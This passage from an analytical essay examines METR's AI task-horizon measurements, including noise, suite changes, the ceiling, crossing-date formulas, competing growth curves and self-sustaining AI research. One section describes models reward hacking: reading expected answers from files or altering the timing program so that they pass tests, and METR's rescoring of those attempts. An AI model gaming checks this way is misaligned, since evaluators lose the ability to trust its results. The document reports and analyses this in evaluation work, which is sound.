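Part of the apparent acceleration in about 2024 could come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, rather than from faster progress. Leading models crossed that stretch in 2023 and 2024, and Lee puts o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, at 40 minutes in December 2024. The horizon could have risen quickly over those two years with only a modest gain in ability.

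The models released after that crossing allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a one-hour horizon, already above the flat stretch. Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time would be 130 days. The flat stretch can't explain this pace, which is much faster than the pace before 2023. These results support a doubling time of roughly four months more than they support the 89-day figure.

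The choice of tasks also changes how fast the horizon appears to grow. METR built TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks to TH1, removing 15 and revising 53. It removed or revised tasks mainly because their descriptions confused people, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily cheat on them. On the new suite, the horizons of older models fell, including two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, while those of recent models rose, including GPT-5's by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. This made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

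ErnestScribbler had found a steadier doubling time, but he varied only the human times and kept the tasks the same. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about 20%. METR considers the new suite better and suspects that its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites may measure slightly different trends. The new doubling time lies within the old interval, but this is only weakly reassuring, because the interval covers the results METR would expect from an entirely fresh set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 tasks in TH1.

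Over a few months, errors of this size can be larger than the actual growth in horizons. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart, and their horizons imply a doubling time of 102 days on TH1 but 188 days on TH1.1. Headlines about a sudden acceleration or slowdown between two releases are usually based on evidence no better than this.

METR also changed the program that runs the agent and gives it tools, moving from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same TH1 tasks, the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR found statistically significant differences in scores for only two of the five models it compared, o3 and GPT-4o, and attributes little of the change between the suites to the new program.

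### What counts as a frontier model

METR fits its trend to frontier models, meaning those with the longest horizon at the time of their release. This suits a forecast of danger, because models that trail the leaders are little help in predicting when the first dangerous model will arrive. METR counts 17 of the 33 models with a TH1 estimate as frontier models, and 11 of the 14 with a TH1.1 estimate.

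Which models belong to this group depends on the same noisy measurements as the trend. On TH1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes, so it didn't break the record of 138 minutes set by GPT-5, which had come out the month before. METR measured 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Inspect, which would have beaten GPT-5's published figure, so whether the model counted could have depended on the choice of testing program.

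Picking record holders also favours lucky estimates. If five equally good models came out in the same season, the one with the highest measured horizon would probably rank first by luck, and the trend line would run through it. This effect grows as METR tests more models. TH1 has only three models from before 2023 but at least ten from 2025, so the bias probably raises the recent end of the line more than the early end and makes growth look slightly faster than it is. Leaving out models that METR didn't test has the opposite effect if one of them would have set a record.

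### The ceiling

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the suite contains tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, because any increase in the horizon H would make the recorded passes more probable.

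The leading models still fail some tasks, and METR's program extends the curve past the longest tasks to the point where it would reach 50%. The result depends on very few attempts. Suppose a model passes 70% of 16-hour tasks and its slope β is 0.4. The formula gives a 50% horizon of about 69 hours. If the model passes 65%, the horizon is 47 hours. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so five percentage points is between one and two tasks, and that difference can move the estimate by 22 hours.

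The slope, β, has a similar effect. A model that passes 70% of the 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 69 hours if β is 0.4 but only 43 hours if β is 0.6. The long tasks can't determine the slope by themselves, so it depends largely on how often the model fails much shorter tasks.

The uncertainty is lopsided as a result. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Some of the random resamples used to compute the interval leave out long tasks that the model failed, which sharply raises the estimated horizon. METR had already said that it didn't think the upper limit for Opus 4.5 reflected the model's real ability, because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out such high values.

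Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Many readers took this as a sign of accelerating progress, though Rein wrote at the time that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". Lee concluded that the newer model is better, but that nobody can tell from METR's data how much better, or whether the acceleration is real.

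Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's task suite can reliably measure. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of the model to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It gave the horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6, so the two intervals alone don't show that Mythos Preview was more capable. The suite can't set a reliable upper limit on the model's horizon, but the lower limit is still informative because METR has plenty of tasks shorter than 8.5 hours.

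The upper bound is what matters for safety, because to show that a model is below a capability threshold, a company has to rule out a horizon above some level. After May 2026, TH1.1 could no longer rule out that the best models had reached Rein's warning level of 40 hours.

One way to get around the ceiling is to use the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Naam reads METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview as four hours, well inside the range that TH1.1 covers. According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so the 80% horizon can extend the record for a few more doublings. Estimates of its length are less trustworthy than estimates of its growth, since analysts who fit different curves to the same data get 80% horizons that differ by a factor of ten or more.

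### How cheating splits the estimate

Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or altering the program that measures their speed. Researchers call this reward hacking, because training rewards models for high scores and so can teach them to pursue the score by any means. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts in its records. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the scores.

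These decisions make little difference for most models, but they largely determined the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as passes. METR did not consider these figures robust.

The three estimates differ so much because the model that cheated was already near the limit of what the test suite could measure. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, passing four honestly, failing two and cheating on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With a slope β of 0.4, these rates give horizons of 8, 53 and 177 hours. If the suite had many harder tasks, the model's failures on them would keep the three estimates closer together.

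None of the three ways of handling cheating measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task, but it may have cheated only because cheating was quicker. Leaving out those attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which overestimates its ability if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to get a pass from a scoring program, which could be dangerous in itself but is different from the ability to do the task.

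If METR counts cheating as failure and newer models cheat more often than older ones, the measured trend will be flatter than the real growth in ability. The difference between 11.3 hours and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. For this model, the scoring rule therefore affects the crossing date more than all of the previous year's disagreements over the doubling time.

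### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR introduced TH2 on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are more open-ended than the old ones and, by METR's estimate, would take humans far longer. The models did much worse on METR's separate tests of judgment.

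Longer tasks extend the range that the tests can measure, because the best models fail more of them. They are also expensive to time. At METR's original rates of pay, a person's attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $2,000 to $4,000 before any bonus, and it might well fail. Kinniment and colleagues set the difficulty of tasks partly by timing people and partly by estimating. Most of the long tasks in TH1.1 already had estimated times.

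Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, which METR tested, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, the level Rein had singled out. Faisal also reports that the task horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

News reports compare the doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days) with the four months usually quoted for METR's earlier chart, which suggests that growth has sped up slightly. Compared with the January 2026 figure of 89 days, it suggests that growth has slowed. Neither comparison is strong evidence of a change. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 alone moved the doubling time since 2024 by 20 days, which is about the gap between 89 and 110 days. A doubling time of 110 days is also within the interval METR gave in January for models since 2023. It is well outside the interval for 2019 to 2025, so the seven-month figure no longer describes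 current growth.

The older measurements roughly agree with the new rate. The horizon was 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and about 40 hours for Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. But the two horizons were measured on different suites, and the four-month figure would be badly wrong if METR's estimates for the longest tasks were too high. If Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, the doubling time over those seven months would be more than nine months. The same error matters much less over the whole period since GPT-4, for which the doubling time is 4.4 months with a 40-hour horizon for Astra and 4.9 months with a 20-hour one.

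METR's own checks on TH2 include varying the analysis and examining how well the curves fit. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October that readers interpret horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Such a plot can show, for example, whether success falls steadily as tasks get longer or stays level across part of the range, but not whether the human times are right. Checking those times would take more people working for more weeks, and Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title that the abilities in question "are getting harder to measure".

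### Other yardsticks, and horizons inferred from them

If horizons grew faster after 2023 only because of METR's choice of tasks, other AI tests should show no such speed-up. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A combined score is less limited by the ceiling of any one test suite, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks once models have mastered the old ones.

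Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The timing and rough size of this change match METR's data, where the task horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November research update, gives more recent growth rates of 14 points a year since late 2024, from Epoch, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025, from OpenAI's own version of the index.

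Naam writes that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. By this rule of thumb, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, or 2.8 times a year, and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points. Both are close to METR's 3.6 months for TH2, but the agreement is only limited support for that figure because the rule was itself fitted to METR's horizons. The index does show independently that progress sped up after early 2024 and has not slowed since.

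Horizons calculated from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, double about every five months, but at the start of 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's. As with METR's own suites, the growth rate varies much less between sets of tasks than the horizon length does. The UK AI Security Institute has also estimated horizons for cyber tasks.

METR takes weeks to test a model and skips some models, so forecasters increasingly infer horizons from other scores. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) estimated Claude Mythos's horizon in April, before METR had published one. He combined the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 19 models and compared the scores with METR's horizons. For the 14 models of the reasoning era, a fitted line explained 97.7% of the variation and predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos.

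METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" a month later shows that Donahue's estimate wasn't much too high, but it can't show whether the estimate was too low. TH1.1 stops being reliable at 16 hours, so METR's figure is as consistent with a horizon of 30 or 50 hours as with one of 16.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, went further beyond the data. According to Naam, Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the working week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra on TH2, which is some evidence that the relation still held one or two doublings above the old ceiling. Such estimates become less reliable the further they go beyond the data, even as predictions of METR's own results and leaving aside Naam's doubts about real research.

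Small errors in the conversion grow quickly as scores rise. Suppose a future model scores 25 points above Mythos Preview, which is less than two years of growth at 14 points a year. At five points per doubling, its 80% horizon would be 32 times Mythos Preview's four hours, or 128 hours. At six points per doubling, it would be 72 hours. It is hard to tell from the existing data whether five or six is right, because METR's horizon measurements are least precise for the most capable models in the sample.

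Donahue got his close fit between the ECI and horizons by using only reasoning models, and another change in how companies train AI could alter the relation again. Even without a new training method, the relation could change if the scale has another flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found. In that case, horizons inferred from the ECI would be much too short, and only tests with longer tasks could expose the error.

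## From a growth curve to a crossing date

A forecaster who assumes exponential growth needs three numbers to calculate a crossing date: the longest task horizon today (H₀), the horizon at which the danger begins (H*) and the doubling time (D). After t months the horizon is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

and the danger begins when H(t) reaches H*. Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for t gives

crossing date = start date + D × log₂(H*/H₀)

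The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and each of them takes D months.

### Dates from a 16-hour horizon

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. A work-month is 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. Models will reach it after 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, the rate in METR's November 2026 update, or after 24 months if each takes seven, the long-run rate since 2019. A work-year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away, which would take 25 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one.

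| Task length | Success rate | Doublings from April 2026 | Date if D = 3.6 months | Date if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 h) | 50% | 1.3 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Work-month (167 h) | 50% | 3.4 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 h) | 50% | 7.0 | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| Work-week (40 h) | 80% | 3.7 | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| Work-month (167 h) | 80% | 5.8 | January 2028 | August 2029 |
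| Work-year (2,000 h) | 80% | 9.3 | February 2029 | September 2031 |

The first row can already be checked. Faisal reports a task length of one working week for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which fits the faster rate and is four months too early for the slower one. The agreement with the faster rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 3.6-month figure comes from the same METR update as the measurement of Astra.

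The 80% rows start from a horizon of about 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, a little below the four hours that Naam reads from METR's chart. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.4 doublings to every target, which delays the dates by eight or nine months at the faster rate and almost 17 at the slower one. Using Naam's four hours would make the 80% dates one to three months earlier.

These dates also depend on the two horizons growing equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon has since grown faster than that, from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about three hours for Mythos Preview eight months later, or one doubling every 2.8 months, though part of that rise may come from METR's change of task suite. That growth doesn't support the earlier view of readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons*,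 an essay from early 2026, that the two growth rates had diverged. They thought so because the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 lay on a straight line through earlier models while its 50% horizon had risen sharply.

Other doubling times give dates in between. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) estimate a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it. At that rate, agents would reach the work-month in June 2027 and the work-year in September 2028. They describe their projections as an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

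METR dates each model by its developer's first public announcement, so the formula predicts when a model that crosses the threshold will be announced. The developer has the model before then, so the crossing date inside the company is earlier.

### How errors move the date

If the true value of H₀ or H* differs from the assumed one by a factor k, the crossing date moves by D × log₂ k, however far away the target is. A factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, and a factor of ten moves it by 3.3, which is 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

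METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With D at 3.6 months, starting from 8.5 hours instead of 16 delays every date by just over three months, and starting from 55 hours brings every date forward by more than six. The date for reaching a work-month could then fall anywhere from October 2026 to July 2027. Uncertainty about which task length is dangerous can matter more. If it could be anywhere from a work-month to a work-year, the possible dates span 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one, even with perfect measurements.

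The effect of an error in the doubling time, D, grows with the number of doublings left, because the error recurs at each one. If D is one month too short, the forecast is 3.4 months too early for the work-month and seven months too early for the work-year. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A work-month was then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving o1's horizon would have delayed the date by 0.6 years, while doubling D would have delayed it by 4.8 years.

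The two kinds of error are usually related, because forecasters estimate D from the same measurements that give them H₀. A line from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026 gives a doubling time of 4.6 months and puts the work-month 15 months away. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was only eight hours, the target is one doubling further off, D rises to 5.2 months, and the wait becomes 23 months. The lower H₀ alone would add less than five months to the wait, and the higher D adds almost three more.

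A single jump can also be hard to tell from a change in growth rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the results of public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after, but argues that newer internal models rule this out. A single jump acts like an error in H₀ and brings all later dates forward by the same amount, while faster growth brings the work-year date forward by about twice as much as the work-month date.

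Kwa and colleagues tested how noise in their data affected the forecast date for work-month tasks. For each source of noise, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times and recalculated the date. They resampled the tasks, the agents' attempts and the list of models, varied the task weighting and regularisation strength, and multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the spread of real attempts. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date to around 2027, but they had little confidence in that result because it was based on seven models.

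The interval covers only measurement noise. It doesn't account for later changes in the growth rate, how well the results carry over to real work, or any bias shared by all the human times. If we start from the 16-hour horizon of April 2026, both of the 50% dates for a work-month, April 2027 and April 2028, come before the interval begins. Even a return to seven-month doublings would leave the forecast earlier than the interval, because fast growth since the original paper has put the models well ahead of its trend line.

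### Doublings that take less and less time

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project's model of AI timelines has a parameter for this, which it calls the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". In the simplest version, with difficulty measured in calendar time, every doubling takes r times as long as the previous one. The first takes D months, the second rD and the third r²D, so n doublings take

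D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into D/(1 − r) months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months (D = 3.6) and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (r = 0.9), that happens after 36 months, in April 2029. If r is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth slows but never stops.

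| Change in length of each doubling | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| 10% shorter | 11 | 19 | 36 |
| 5% shorter | 11 | 22 | 72 |
| No change | 12 | 25 | Never |
| 10% longer | 14 | 34 | Never |

How much the doubling time changes with each doubling hardly affects the forecast date for a work-month horizon, because that date is too near for the doublings to shrink or stretch much. The dates for a work-year horizon span a year and a half. Raising the change per doubling from 5% to 15% moves the date of an infinite horizon by four years.

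Kwa and colleagues argue that an infinite horizon has a sensible meaning. If an AI could do every task that human experts can do, whatever its length, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon would have no upper limit. It would only need to keep going as long as people can, which doesn't require it to be all-powerful. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

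The argument shows that the curve must bend upwards before such a system exists, but not when the bend starts or what the value of r is. The horizon could grow exponentially for another ten years and then rise sharply within months. The argument also extends the scale to lengths for which nobody has defined the tasks. METR says in its January note that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's tests can't distinguish the two because none involves repeated exchanges with a person.

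The same note accepts the argument for eventual superexponential growth as good, but objects that there are few data on how sharply the curve will bend, which the AI Futures model depends on heavily. Changing this one parameter can move the model's date for the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

Past task horizons are consistent with different crossing dates. The horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and every 4.4 months between GPT-4 and Astra. A curve in which each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last passes through the horizons of all three models. It reaches a work-year in December 2027 and infinity around the end of 2030. Two straight lines on a log scale, meeting at GPT-4, also pass through these points. If the second line continues, the horizon reaches a work-year in about October 2028 and roughly 66 work-years at the end of 2030.

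More data points are of limited help. Part of the measured acceleration may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. They also emphasise that horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the exponential trend is an observation, not an assumption of the method. In January, METR (2026) noted that the points lay slightly less close to a straight line than before when it combined the new TH1.1 results with the TH1 estimates for models from before 2023. Either a bend in the trend or a single change in the growth rate would look like this.

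A superexponential forecast can be too fast even if doubling times are shrinking. In 2025 the forum user tdko compared GPT-5 with the superexponential line from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The line showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, more than three doublings short, and tdko took this as strong evidence against the superexponential model. The gap is evidence against that line's combination of starting point, speed and curvature, but it is much weaker evidence on whether doubling times are shrinking. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had come close to four hours.

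### Growth that levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) use METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, grows fastest at an inflection point halfway to its final height, and then flattens towards a ceiling. Their best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so if that fit is right, the fastest growth had ended eight months before they published.

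Ge and colleagues' date depends on how they measured the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally at two seconds and at two hours. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. On that scale, the early models' horizons are so close to zero that they hardly influence the curve, and a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determine where it bends. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was not fitted to minimise that error. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's exponential has two.

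Models released since then have exceeded the curve's implied ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling is twice the June 2025 horizon. On TH1.1, o3 had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 3 hours 34 minutes in August, so the ceiling should lie between four and about seven hours. The lower end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, which is above that range. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is also well above it, and Astra's horizon of a working week is more than five times its upper end.

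Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for the ability of the underlying language model and one for the reasoning skill that developers began to train with o1. In the fit, the underlying ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning passed its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so nobody could have told the two curves apart using models released before that summer.

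This model also has a ceiling. By June 2026 each of its two factors was at least halfway to its maximum, so the horizon could at most quadruple after that. At METR's seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's TH1 horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to about seven hours by July 2026, which puts the ceiling at no more than about 28 hours. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is higher, but the gap is less than a factor of two, which is a normal error for a single horizon, and METR measured it on a different task suite. The result counts against the fitted curve but doesn't quite rule it out. Models from 2027 should settle the question, because an exponential with a doubling time of 3.6 months would reach about 130 hours by March of that year.

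The idea behind the model does not depend on these dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids, spaced evenly in time, can look exponential for a long while and still level off after the last one. If progress comes from a series of technologies that are each eventually exhausted, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that new ones will keep arriving. But in a product of this kind the growth rate can only fall, because each factor contributes less as it approaches its ceiling, and the real growth rate rose after 2023. Ge and colleagues account for the rise in their fitted model by switching the reasoning factor on only for models trained to reason. This in effect lets a new technology arrive without warning, and another could arrive the same way.

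METR doesn't use sigmoids because, as it warns on its tracker page, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is visible. The formula for a sigmoid shows why. When the horizon is at 5% of its ceiling, the sigmoid lies 5% below the exponential it initially follows, and at 25% of the ceiling it lies 25% below. If the true ceiling were 160 hours, about a work-month, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would be only 25% below the exponential, which is too little to notice when single measurements are uncertain by a factor of two. The absence of a visible slowdown in 2026 is therefore good evidence against a ceiling of ten hours but almost no evidence against one of 160 hours.

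Ge and colleagues agree that the data alone are not enough to choose between the curves, and they still find continued exponential growth plausible. The choice has to depend on what is driving the growth and whether it can last.

### What could slow the growth

The speed-up since 2024 coincided with a new use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. At first, companies used only a tiny part of their training compute for this, so they could expand it very quickly. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without much effect on the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up 50%, it can at most double before it has to grow at the same pace as total training compute.

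*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown on these grounds. According to the essay, horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and would return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning became a large part of spending. The essay also treats the gain from the faster years as lasting. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven make horizons about ten times longer than they would have been, a gain equal to about two years of progress at the slower pace.

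METR's November 2026 update showed no clear sign of such a slowdown. But the prediction also allowed for one in 2027, and a slowdown that began in the autumn would not yet show in a trend line fitted over several years. A slowdown in 2027 would come too late to change the work-month date very much. Suppose the doubling time stays at 3.6 months until January 2027 and then returns to seven months. The horizon would be about 90 hours in January and would reach a work-month in July 2027, only three months later than without the slowdown. It would reach a work-year in August 2029 instead of May 2028.

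In 2025, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act as agents would more likely raise the growth rate above its earlier trend, since this kind of training may lengthen horizons with less computing power than the earlier kind. They granted that it could instead be a one-off boost that ends when the easy gains are gone.

Long tasks are also difficult for reinforcement learning, which works less well where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited by Newsroom America. A program can check a short piece of code in seconds, but if a task takes weeks to produce a result, each attempt yields only one verdict in that time. Developers may find ways to reward intermediate steps, and recent gains on week-long tasks suggest they have had some success, but METR's long tasks are still ones that can be scored.

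Computing power is the other main concern. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the most impressive models of early 2025 were trained with at least 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and doubted that capacity existed for many more increases of that size within five years. *METR Time Horizons* puts the limit at around 2030, after which further growth at the same pace would cost trillions of dollars. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists electrical power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

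Their figures give a rough idea of the effect. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that training a model to a given level takes about a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. "Effective compute", the product of the two, has therefore grown about 13-fold a year. If the supply of computing power stopped growing while algorithms improved at the same rate, effective compute would only triple each year. Assuming that each doubling of the horizon needs the same percentage increase in effective compute, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 8.5. It might rise further, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. A complete stop is an extreme case, and a partial slowdown would have a smaller effect.

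None of these limits would necessarily take effect soon. The METR team that spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But the team changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the investigation and said it had no confidence in the conclusion. At the faster doubling time, the trend would reach tasks of one work-month within 12 months of October 2026, but not tasks of one work-year.

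### Whether faster AI research can sustain itself

Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have. They thought this automation would shorten the remaining time until horizons reached a work-month. How far AI can speed up its own development depends on whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one. A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR has worked out the condition that determines which happens.

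They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no increase in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. The feedback has three steps. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research effort produces more efficient algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, and the condition is

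(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first term already allows for good ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is proportionally larger than the last. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the acceleration fades unless outside inputs keep growing. So even fully automating AI research would not guarantee runaway progress, because good ideas might become harder to find faster than AI systems became better at finding them.

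Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the effort that goes into improving it have both been tripling each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. These figures imply that algorithms and computing power together add about 17 points a year, close to the measured 14 to 16, so this part of the calculation looks sound. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

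They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.6. They conclude that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining but note that the gain per point has been rising. Over 15 points, roughly a year of progress, a gain of 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold rise in research productivity, while 15% compounds to an eightfold rise.

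The 9% is by far the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, which vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff reported speed-ups as high as 12 times. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because an engineer who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

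Another method in the paper suggests a lower figure. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the middle term equals the share of the budget spent on running AI models as researchers, multiplied by a number that Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. For a gain of 9%, that share would have to be between 30% and 60%, and the paper suggests it is probably still low. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. The estimate behind the 0.15 to 0.3 range is old and combines two unrelated studies, so this doesn't refute the 9%, but it is a reason to think the loop may be weaker than 0.6.

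The share is rising fast, however. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. More AI labour strengthens the feedback, but it also means research effort has been growing faster than the threefold a year assumed in the calculation. If effort were growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency still only tripled, the return to research would be lower and the threshold would rise from 15% to about 23%.

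Shortages could weaken the loop as it speeds up. If AI can write and run experiments but can't judge which ones are worth running, human judgment limits the pace, however many AI workers a company adds. The shortage of computing power for experiments that Davidson describes would also limit it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect the elasticities to change over time, and an acceleration that sustains itself for a while could still die out. They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI systems might become very good at optimising AI training without improving as quickly at other work, in which case the horizon on software and research tasks could grow much faster than horizons elsewhere.

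AI can bring a crossing date forward even without a self-sustaining acceleration. Algorithms account for about seven of the 17 index points a year implied by the paper's figures, and computing power accounts for the other ten. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, the total would rise to about 24 points a year. If each doubling of the horizon still took the same number of points, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to about 2.5, and the horizon would reach a work-year 18 months after April 2026 instead of 25. The 3.6 months may already include part of that effect, since AI was helping with research while the latest models in METR's data were being developed. A forecaster who takes the measured doubling time and then subtracts more time for AI's help would count that part twice.

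## Whether test results carry over to real work

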